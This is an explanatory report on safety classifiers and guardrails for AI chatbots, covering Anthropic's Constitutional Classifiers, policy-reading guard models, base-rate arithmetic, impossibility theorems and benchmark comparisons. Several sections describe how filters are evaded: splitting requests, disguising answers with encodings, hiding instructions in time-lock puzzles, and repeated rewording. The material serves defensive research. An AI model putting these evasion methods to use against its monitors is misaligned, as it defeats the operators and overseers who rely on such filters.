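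Developers can extract a probability from the model, but it may not be very useful. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of filters for robot instructions, tried to set a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of harmless instructions. The scores from gpt-oss-safeguard were so close to 1 that the threshold had to be within a hundred-millionth of 1, and some verdicts changed from one run to the next. The researchers ran the model three times and flagged an instruction if at least two runs did.

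### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in January 2025, combine written rules with fine-tuning. The company built them to protect Claude against "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. One version covered chemical weapons.

The process begins with a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content in plain English. The harmful list includes obtaining restricted chemicals and getting around export controls. The harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking and the properties of household products. It also contains odd entries, such as purifying natural gas, increasing one's concentration at work and developing release systems for a computer program. These share words with the harmful list, so they seem designed to stop the classifier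 from relying on vocabulary. Crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as insider trading, also count as harmless because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods, all of which change the wording but keep the meaning. They also add ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors.

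Next, the developers fine-tune two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Finally, the developers try many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and keep the one that catches the most jailbreak attempts without exceeding set limits on false positives. For example, the system was allowed to refuse at most 5% of single questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A similar limit applied to OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that AI models tend to refuse.

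Because developers choose thresholds this way, the harmless rules also help to catch attacks. If the classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, the developers have to raise the threshold to stay within the limits, and more attacks get through. Training on the harmless categories lowers those scores, so the developers can lower the threshold. Sharma and colleagues reported that including these categories improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%.

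In tests, fine-tuned classifiers based on Haiku stopped more attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, did when prompted with instructions alone or with instructions and 32 examples. Adding more examples generally helped, but the larger model would then have to process more text with every request.

### Reading request and answer together

Further testing showed that attackers could evade the two classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by getting the model to disguise its answer. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, therefore replaces the pair with an "exchange classifier". It reads the request first, then checks the answer in batches alongside the request, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be clearly harmful next to the question. This required no special training, since the existing request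 classifier also worked on whole exchanges.

Human testers found two serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is less than half the older design's rate, but the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only two cases. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model had to check the answers.

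To reduce computation, the researchers built a staged system in which a lightweight classifier checks every request and a more accurate one checks only those the first flags. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag there only triggers a second check. This adds a little computing time, and a harmless request is refused only if the second stage also makes a mistake. A miss at the first stage is more serious because the request never reaches the second stage, so the operator sets the first threshold low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares passing a flagged request to the second stage with passing a customer's request to a manager.

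In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads all of Claude's layers. If its score exceeds the first threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines their totals, before converting them into scores between 0 and 1:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose a chemistry student's question gets a total of 2 from the probe, a score of 0.88, and a total of −3 from the classifier, a score of 0.05. The combined total is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, a score of 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the student gets an answer, although the probe alone would have blocked the question. Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two fine-tuned classifiers.

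The researchers also had to change how the probe learned. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pulls the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5. The researchers instead gave each position *t* a weight that grows with its current harm total *z*ₜ, averaged over 16 tokens:

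weight of *t* = e^(*z*ₜ) / (sum of e^(*z*) over all positions)

If a harmful conversation has a total of −2 at its harmless beginning and 3 at its harmful part, the weights are 0.007 and 0.993. The beginning therefore hardly affects training, and the probe can score it as harmless. In a harmless conversation, a high total at any position gets most of the weight, so training strongly pushes it down.

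Other companies divide the work differently. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds, so it passes requests with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends only those in between to a large language model. In their tests, this combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone and used the large model for 8% of requests, although the margins of error were wide. OpenAI uses small classifiers to find content about sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, which Safety Reasoner then examines. The small classifiers only have to recognise the topic, which is easier than recognising harm.

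### The case for classifiers and their costs

The main argument for learned classifiers is that they can recognise harmful requests that nobody has listed. They learn how words combine from many examples, and developers can improve them with more data or a larger model. Most also give a score, so the operator can adjust the balance between misses and false alarms without changing the classifier.

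Learned classifiers need labelled data. OpenAI says traditional classifiers are trained on thousands of hand-picked examples, which take time and money to collect. Synthetic examples are cheaper but can contain errors. Sharma and colleagues found that poor attack examples could make a classifier worse, and they left out one automated source because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories.

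Computing is another cost for the larger designs. Staging reduces the bill but leaves the operator with several models to maintain.

Decisions also become harder to explain. A person can read the weights in a bag-of-words classifier and see that "poison" pushed a request over the threshold. The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' compute estimate would have 188,416 weights, one for each activation at a token, and none corresponds to a word.

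Changing the policy is slow too, because developers have to relabel or replace the relevant examples and then retrain the model. With a constitution, they can more easily replace examples by editing a rule and generating new ones from it, but they still have to retrain.

### How far a written policy restores control

Supporters of policy-reading models reply that written rules solve the last two problems. Anyone with access to the policy can read it, and changing a rule only means editing the text. OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, and developers can read the model's reasoning. But it acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

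A readable policy is useful only if the model follows it. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a policy and deleting only the rules they broke, which should have changed the verdict from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% if it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, although it had been trained specifically to apply policies written by users (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025, *DynaGuard*). Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, reduced DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

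Li and colleagues built their own model, also called LPG, to fix this. It names the rule that the text breaks, and it runs faster because it replaces most of the written reasoning with a few internal steps. Sadhu and colleagues then tested LPG and found that the problem remained. The model cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when they replaced that clause with a permissive one.

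They call this "rule blindness". In one of their examples, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. A filter correctly flags the case, but it still does so when the rule is removed or replaced with an unrelated one. None of the fast detectors they tested depended on the rule, and some, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, never receive it. Step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem, but it is also what makes policy-reading models slow.

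A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable record of how it reached its verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning may contain invented material that does not reflect the policy. *ConsisGuard* (2026) proposes checking whether an explanation names the relevant rule and connects it to the request. This check would catch vague explanations, but LPG's correct citations show that a model can name the right rule without basing its verdict on it. A better test is to delete or reverse the rule and see whether the verdict changes. *SingGuard* (2026) uses a similar idea in training, with examples whose labels change when the policy does.

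Long policies with exceptions are also hard for models to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke, which is harder than deciding whether to flag it. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, gave exactly the right list in 54% of cases when the rules were independent and 35% when some rules modified others. Some of its mistakes resembled those of a keyword list, such as treating a forbidden statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot was only quoting or rejecting it.

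Breaking the policy into parts helped the smaller models. With the full set of interacting rules, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b produced the right list in 2% of cases. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, the figure rose to 42%. But the policies averaged 29 rules, so each conversation needed about 29 separate checks.

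## What base rates and theory imply

Most people who use an AI system want nothing harmful from it, so harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Even a filter that rarely flags a harmless request can therefore produce mostly false alarms.

### From error rates to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the coverage and *f* the false-positive rate. The filter correctly flags a share *b* × *c* of all requests and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is therefore:

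precision = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor AI models, uses the same formula to estimate how well a monitor would work when harmful cases are rare.

Suppose that a service receives a million messages, of which 0.05%, or 500, are harmful. A filter with 80% coverage and a 1% false-positive rate catches 400 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,500 harmless messages, which is 9,995. Only about 4% of its flags are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would make about 1,000 false alarms and its precision would be 29%. The same filter does far better where harmful messages are more common:

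| Share of messages that are harmful | Precision with 1% false positives | Precision with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.05% | 4% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 7% |

Even if the filter with 1% false positives caught all 500 harmful messages, its precision would rise only to 4.8%. Before filtering, the odds that a message is harmful are 1 to 1,999. A flag multiplies these odds by *c* / *f*, which is 80 for this filter at 80% coverage, so they become about 1 to 25. For half the flags to be correct, *c* / *f* would have to be 1,999. At 80% coverage, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

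Test results can therefore look much better than live performance. With Jev's error rates in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, its precision would fall from 97% to about 0.5% at a base rate of 0.05%. That estimate is probably too low, because the harmless prompts in the experiment deliberately resembled harmful ones, and ordinary messages should cause fewer false alarms.

*StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents, used a base rate of 8.1%. A pattern-based monitor caught 86% of the harmful runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 8.9%, barely better than the 8.1% expected from flagging runs at random. A language model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of the harmful runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so its precision was about 60%. At a base rate of 0.05%, even the judge's precision would be below 1%.

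### Adding a second stage

A staged system improves precision because the first filter, which uses little compute, raises the base rate for the more accurate second one. In the example with 1% false positives, the first filter passes on 10,395 messages, of which about 4% are harmful, compared with 0.05% of all messages. If the second stage has 90% coverage and a 5% false-positive rate, it flags 360 of the 400 harmful messages and about 500 of the 9,995 harmless ones, for a precision of about 42%. However, the two stages together catch only 72% of all harmful messages, compared with 80% for the first filter alone.

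This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. But the harmless messages that reach the second stage are those the first stage wrongly flagged, so they are likely to be harder than average to classify. If the second stage wrongly flagged 30% of them instead of 5%, precision would be 11%.

An operator can also raise the base rate by limiting what it checks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests reserving some checks for important decisions, such as large money transfers. In its hypothetical example, a detector's precision rises from 8.3% to 47.6% when the share of interactions that are attacks rises from 0.1% to 1%.

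### Whether 0.05% is a realistic base rate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, the same rate as in the example. This is a reasonable starting point for a filter that decides when to offer a helpline, because such a filter is meant to detect roughly the same signs.

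The estimate for suicidal thoughts is a poor guide to how many requests are harmful. Many people who mention such thoughts are asking for support rather than dangerous information, and the estimate does not cover requests about weapons or hacking. Each kind of harm needs its own base rate. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A service that assesses users rather than single messages may also start from a higher base rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is three times the share of messages, even though the message figure also counts implicit signs.

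Rates this low are also hard to measure. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary messages, the measured rate would be 0.05% even if no message contained a real sign. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its figures, and that the figures may change significantly. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. So the 0.05% figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude for one kind of risk.

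### Choosing a threshold by cost

Whether a precision of 4% is acceptable depends on what the service does with a flag. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that a request has probability *p* of being harmful, a false alarm costs *A*, a miss costs *M* and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the request has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is cheaper when:

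*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

The best threshold can be far below 50%. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

The costs below are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary:

| Action | Assumed costs | Act if the probability of harm exceeds | Equivalent classifier score |
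|---|---|---:|---:|
| Show a helpline box | A miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| Block the request | A miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm | 10% | 0.996 |
| Report the user to the police | A false alarm is 3 times as bad as a miss | 75% | 0.9998 |

The last column is needed because a classifier's score is often not the true probability of harm. The column assumes a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. In that training data, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is harmful. In traffic with 1,999 harmless messages for each harmful one, the same score means odds of only 9 to 1,999, a probability of 0.45%. That probability is high enough to justify showing a helpline but too low to justify blocking a message. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction, assuming that only the base rate differs between the training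 data and the traffic.

Whether a filter is better than none also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The filter with 4% precision makes 25 false alarms for every harmful message it catches, so it is worth using if a miss is more than 25 times as bad as a false alarm. By the values in the table, it is good enough for helplines but not for blocking. The staged system makes about 1.4 false alarms per catch, which is good enough for blocking but not for automatic reports to the police.

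The threshold can be much lower when a flag only sends a conversation to a human reviewer than when it triggers a direct report, because a false alarm then takes up some of the reviewer's time and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy. But reviewers can read only so many conversations, and the single filter would send them more than 10,000 for every million messages.

Research on suicide prevention supports using imprecise filters to trigger mild actions. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) discusses calculations by Ross and colleagues for patients in US primary care. A prediction tool with a 5% false-positive rate that led to safety planning and phone calls would be cost-effective if as few as 0.8% of flagged patients later attempted suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the figure was 1.7%. These tools assess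 patients rather than chat messages, so the percentages do not apply directly to chat filters.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that low precision may not matter if a flag does the person no harm and the help has other benefits. They also acknowledge that frequent false alarms can make clinicians stop paying attention. Users might similarly learn to ignore a helpline box that appears too often. The formula can give a threshold only after someone has judged how bad each kind of error is.

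### When harmful and harmless users type the same words

Some of a filter's errors would remain even with unlimited data and computing power, because people with different aims can send identical requests. The calculations above leave out this limit and treat error rates as improvable through better engineering.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A student, a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a virus more dangerous might ask it. Suppose 1,000 people send this exact question and ten of them mean harm. A filter that reads only the question can't distinguish those ten from the rest. Its precision on this question is 1% if it flags everyone, and it misses all ten if it flags no one. Flagging half of the 1,000 at random would catch about five of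 the ten, but precision would still be about 1%.

This limits the performance of the whole filter. Suppose that 100 of the 500 harmful messages in a million use wording that also appears in 9,900 harmless messages. A filter that makes no mistakes on any other message can let the shared wording through, which gives 80% coverage and 100% precision, or flag it, which gives 100% coverage and about 5% precision. No filter that reads only these words can achieve 100% on both.

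More context can help only if it is reliable. Earlier messages may show that the student is revising for an exam, but Wybitul points out that the user also supplies that context and can easily make it up. He proposes verifying users' identities or qualifications instead, which adds information that the text does not contain.

The importance of this problem depends on how often harmful and innocent requests share the same wording. Few innocent requests are worded like an explicit request for help with a murder, but many questions in biology and cybersecurity have common legitimate uses. A harmful project can also consist entirely of such questions, so no single request reveals its purpose.

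### Limits on judging meaning

Researchers have also tried to prove limits on what filters can do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "syntactic" censorship, which checks for particular patterns such as listed slurs, from "semantic" censorship, which judges what a text means or does. Keyword lists are syntactic, and learned classifiers generally attempt semantic censorship.

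Their first argument concerns text that contains a program or step-by-step instructions. It uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have it. For example, a program that runs a long calculation and then deletes the user's files is harmful only if the calculation ends. A filter that judged every such program correctly could therefore determine whether any given calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

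The theorem assumes programs of unlimited length and computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real systems, which have neither. They point to antivirus software as evidence that judging programs is also hard in practice.

Their other main theorem covers texts of limited length, but applies to the model's answers rather than users' requests. It assumes that the model can disguise its answer with any reversible code the user describes, that the filter does not know the code, and that a disguised harmful answer still counts as harmful if the user can decode it. Under these assumptions, a filter must allow every answer or none.

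The proof relies on the fact that a code can match any text with any other. For any innocent answer, some code turns a forbidden answer into it. Since the filter cannot rule out that code, it has to treat every innocent answer as forbidden.

This definition of harm is very broad. With a suitable code, a cake recipe could stand for anything, but the user learns something dangerous only if the model used that code. A filter that also reads the request might detect the instructions for using the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not apply to such a filter and that they have not proved filtering requests impossible. They still expect such filtering to be unreliable, partly because users can split a harmful task into harmless parts and ask for them in separate conversations, though users must then know how to fit the parts together. They conclude that developers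 should treat misuse as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter for its answers exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts break the rule. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, so a keyword filter can enforce its list perfectly, but the list may describe harm poorly. If no algorithm can decide the rule, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and any filter that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

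A filter that errs on infinitely many texts may still err rarely, because almost all of those texts may never occur. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden answer while blocking permitted ones as rarely as one likes. It allows a large but finite set of permitted answers that covers nearly everything users receive, and it blocks the rest. The proof gives no general way to build this filter, but it shows that these theorems set no minimum for a filter's average error rate.

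Exact enforcement may also be easier while a program is running. A monitor that can observe and stop every action the program takes can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, even though no filter could always predict those actions from the program's text.

### Limits on fast filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues address request filtering directly in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which they revised as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects, has no access to the model's internal workings and must let most harmless requests through. The theorem also assumes that harmless requests are varied and that "time-lock puzzles" exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut for anyone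 but its creator. Cryptographers have proposed several, but their security depends on unproved assumptions.

Under these conditions, there is a model for which no such filter works. The model will act on some harmful requests that the filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones.

The proof hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that looks like a string of random numbers. The puzzle replaces the random choices that text-generating software normally makes, so the result reads like an ordinary harmless request. The model has enough time to recover and solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. If a fast filter could tell these requests from harmless ones, it could also tell the puzzle from random numbers, which the proof's assumptions rule out. Unlike Glukhov and colleagues' disguised answers, this method doesn't require the user and the model to share a secret.

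The theorem shows that no fast external filter works for every possible model, but not that every model has this weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further by concluding that the results should hold for any filter-based system. The researchers designed the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues admitted in 2025 that its behaviour might be "contrived".

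They gave two reasons to take the result seriously anyway. First, an outside body that imposes a filter may not know what is inside the model, so it needs a filter that works for any model. Second, weaknesses that look artificial in theory have later caused real damage. In 2016, for example, attackers stole more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

Ball and colleagues also found some experimental support when they tested two small filters with 1,097 known attack prompts. Llama Guard let through 34% of the plain prompts and between 66% and 88% of the encoded ones, depending on the encoding method. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts, and encoding made less difference. These codes were much simpler than time-lock puzzles, and an operator could block many of them by refusing text that the filter can't read. That would not stop the requests in the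 proof, which look like normal text.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as much computing power to safety as to capability. The theorem supports this only for someone who wants a guarantee against every attack on any model. It also does not cover filters with access to the model's internal workings, such as probes, which need little extra computation.

### Ordinary and determined users

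These proofs matter little for ordinary users. A person in crisis who asks about suicide usually has no reason to encode the question, and neither does a programmer asking how to kill a frozen process. For them, the main problems are low base rates, ambiguous wording and ordinary classifier errors.

A determined user can keep rewording a harmful request until one version gets past the filter. If the filter has an 80% chance of catching each version, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 89%. If it has a 99% chance of catching each version, the chance that at least one gets through is 10% for ten versions and 63% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

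Amer and colleagues show why a filter with a low average error rate can still allow large expected losses. If a share α of requests comes from attackers, each of these requests succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per request is at least α × σ × λ. For example, if one request in a million comes from an attacker, half of those succeed, and each success causes $10 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $5 per request. Better accuracy on everyone else's requests would not reduce this figure.

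An imperfect filter can still be useful. In the same formula, halving the attackers' chance of success halves the minimum expected loss. A filter can also stop people who would give up after one refusal. In the example with 80% coverage, someone who made ten attempts would trigger about eight flags, giving the service a reason to look at the account.

Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules for AI systems set a tolerated error rate instead of requiring that a system never produce anything harmful. The rules should also state what kind of use and what kind of attacker that rate applies to.

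## Laboratory comparisons on labelled requests

Error rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own requests. Laboratory comparisons avoid this problem by giving several filters the same requests and checking their decisions against labels that people or models have assigned.

### A request profile against a trained classifier

The most direct comparison of a profile with a classifier comes from Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*. They wanted a filter for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The filter had to refuse unrelated questions, whether dangerous or merely off-topic, before they reached the chatbot's expensive language model.

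The profile was the average embedding of 86 permitted questions written by an expert. The filter refused any question whose cosine similarity to this average was below a threshold. The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a weight for each number in the embedding and places its boundary where the gap between two groups of examples is widest. It learned from the 86 permitted questions and 86 unrelated ones, which the profile method used only to set its threshold.

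The researchers then tried to confuse both filters by adding one to five export-control terms to unrelated questions. They repeated the test with five embedding models. On the larger of two test sets, with 336 questions, the filters refused these shares:

| Embedding model | Profile, one term | Profile, five terms | SVM, one term | SVM, five terms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multilingual Gemma 2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
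| Japanese BERT | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| BGE-M3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| Multilingual E5 | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| Sentence-BERT | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |

Rzepka and colleagues concluded that the profile was more robust, but this holds only for Gemma 2, which took about ten times as long to run as Sentence-BERT. With the other four embedding models, the SVM refused more questions in 38 of 40 comparisons across the two test sets. The SVM also did well on 34 unrelated questions in English without added terms, refusing at least 33 with every embedding model, while the profile refused between 27 and 34.

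The study's main weakness is that it tested the filters only on questions they should have refused. All 86 permitted questions went into training, so the study could not measure a false-positive rate. A filter that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the profile's near-perfect results with Gemma 2 may partly reflect a strict threshold. The threshold suited the 86 training questions, but new permitted questions could be further from the average and be wrongly refused.

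### Cheap classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar data

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, asked whether classifiers that run on ordinary processors could replace fine-tuned language models. They extended the approach of PromptScreen, an earlier system that used a single SVM. They tested three SVMs and two methods that combine many decision trees, LightGBM and random forest. All five relied mainly on how often words or short runs of letters appeared in a prompt. They compared these classifiers with three larger models, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B and Mamba-130M.

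The data came from nine public collections and contained 43,523 prompts, 55% of them harmful. For the familiar test, the researchers shuffled all nine collections together before dividing them into training and test prompts. For the unfamiliar test, they trained the cheap classifiers, DeBERTa and Gemma on four collections and tested them on the other five. The false-positive rates below follow from the published precision and coverage:

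| Filter | Coverage, familiar | Coverage, unfamiliar | False-positive rate, unfamiliar | Cost per million requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM (words) | 95.5% | 27.0% | about 7% | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 95.9% | 26.0% | about 3% | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa | 95.5% | 47.9% | about 19% | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 97.1% | 66.5% | about 21% | $13.54 |
| Mamba-130M | 95.6% | 97.5% | about 41% | $6.80 |

The SVM nearly matched Gemma on familiar data at one-eightieth of the cost, but its coverage fell sharply on unfamiliar data because a classifier that counts words learns nothing about words missing from its training examples.

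The lightweight classifiers also confidently labelled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless. A staged system that passes only uncertain cases to a second classifier would therefore let these attacks through. When Majhi and colleagues put LightGBM in front of Mamba, only 20% of the unfamiliar prompts reached Mamba.

The unfamiliar test is much weaker evidence for Mamba than its coverage suggests. It contained 3,196 harmful prompts and only 100 harmless ones, of which Mamba wrongly flagged about 41. The researchers ranked the filters by F1, a common measure that combines precision and coverage:

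F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Mamba's F1 on this test was 0.981, slightly below the 0.985 that a filter flagging every prompt would have scored. Mamba had also been trained on about 500,000 examples of hate speech, toxic language and personal data, which made its training broader than that of the other filters.

### Specialised products against general language models

Companies also sell or give away ready-made filters. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), a study from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compared five of these products with six general language models in January and February 2025. Each language model received only a short instruction to print 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

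The test, called BELLS, contained 330 harmless requests and 330 plain harmful ones, 30 for each of 11 kinds of harm. It also included more than 5,000 prompts disguised with jailbreak methods. These are the results for four of the language models, followed by the five products:

| Filter | Coverage, plain requests | Coverage, disguised requests | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
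| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The two coverage headings are reversed in the summary table, but the study's results for each kind of harm match the order used here.

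All six language models scored higher overall than any of the products. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, was a general language model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse depends mostly on a model's general abilities.

The comparison puts Prompt Guard and LLM Guard at a disadvantage because they specialise in recognising jailbreaks. Such a detector could still suit a service whose main model reliably refuses plain harmful requests. But the researchers found that models often answered requests that the same models, when asked directly, classified as harmful, at rates of up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large.

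GPT-4's first place is also less certain because the model produced the first round of labels, and the human checks concentrated on the harmful and borderline requests. Its low false-positive rate may therefore partly reflect its answers matching labels it had produced itself. The researchers acknowledge that some bias may remain.

A smaller general model can do worse than a specialised one on some harmful requests and better on others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B, a general model asked to judge prompts, with Llama Guard, which Meta trained for content moderation. On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard caught 97% with a false-positive rate of 3.0%, while the general model caught 86% with a rate of 4.4%. On jailbreaks, the general model caught 60% and Llama Guard 29%.

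### An industry benchmark

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers newer filters. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the filters. Artificial Analysis says it worked independently, and it published the instructions it gave each model. The other filters included OpenAI's moderation service, two general-purpose gpt-oss models, and guard models from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba.

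Each filter classified 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot, of which about 7% are toxic. Another 1,699 came from WildGuardTest, which mixes human-written and synthetic prompts. The remaining 450 came from XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, along with harmful counterparts.

The headline figure is the average of a filter's three F1 scores. Each collection has equal weight, so an XSTest prompt influences the average roughly 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. F1 also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. A filter with 90% coverage and a 10% false-positive rate on both collections would score about 0.56 on ToxicChat and 0.89 on XSTest.

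Artificial Analysis therefore also reports coverage and false alarms separately, and concludes that no single filter is best, because some caught more harmful requests but blocked more harmless ones. The company advises social platforms and creative tools to favour filters that block less safe content, and clinical or child-safety services to favour filters that miss less harmful content. It also measured speed, because a filter delays every request it checks.

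### Comparisons that include keyword lists or patterns

The closest thing to a keyword list in these four studies is an optional first stage in Majhi and colleagues' system. This stage used regular expressions to look for signs of common attacks and classified 18% of the familiar prompts before they reached LightGBM. Adding it made the system about 1.5 times as fast but lowered its F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. The loss was probably in precision, since the patterns were meant to block requests. If coverage stayed at 96%, precision must have dropped from 98% to about 86%.

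Liu and colleagues included a plain keyword list in their tests of image prompts. On two public collections that they had not written themselves, the list classified only 47% and 49% of prompts correctly. A general language model that received no list classified 75% and 65% correctly, and Liu and colleagues' own system did better still. But their system and the other similarity methods had an advantage that a keyword list cannot have, because the researchers adjusted those methods' thresholds to each collection.

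*Rapid Response* (2024) compared ways of updating a filter after an operator has seen a few examples of a new attack. The methods included writing regular expressions, using embeddings and fine-tuning Llama Guard 2. Fine-tuning reduced successful attacks most, worked best on new variants and caused the smallest rise in refusals of harmless requests. The small rise in refusals was partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers set the fine-tuned model's threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

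Two studies used real requests. *Detecting sensitive content in spoken language*, published by Amazon, tested filters on several million live spoken requests. It compared rules made from about a million stored examples with classifiers trained on a larger set. A simple classifier flagged about twice as many requests as the rules, and neural networks flagged four to six times as many, with precision well above 90%.

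These figures imply a large difference in coverage, although they count only flags and so do not give the coverage of either method. If the rules flagged 100 requests, all correctly, a neural network that flagged 400 with 90% precision would have caught 360 harmful ones.

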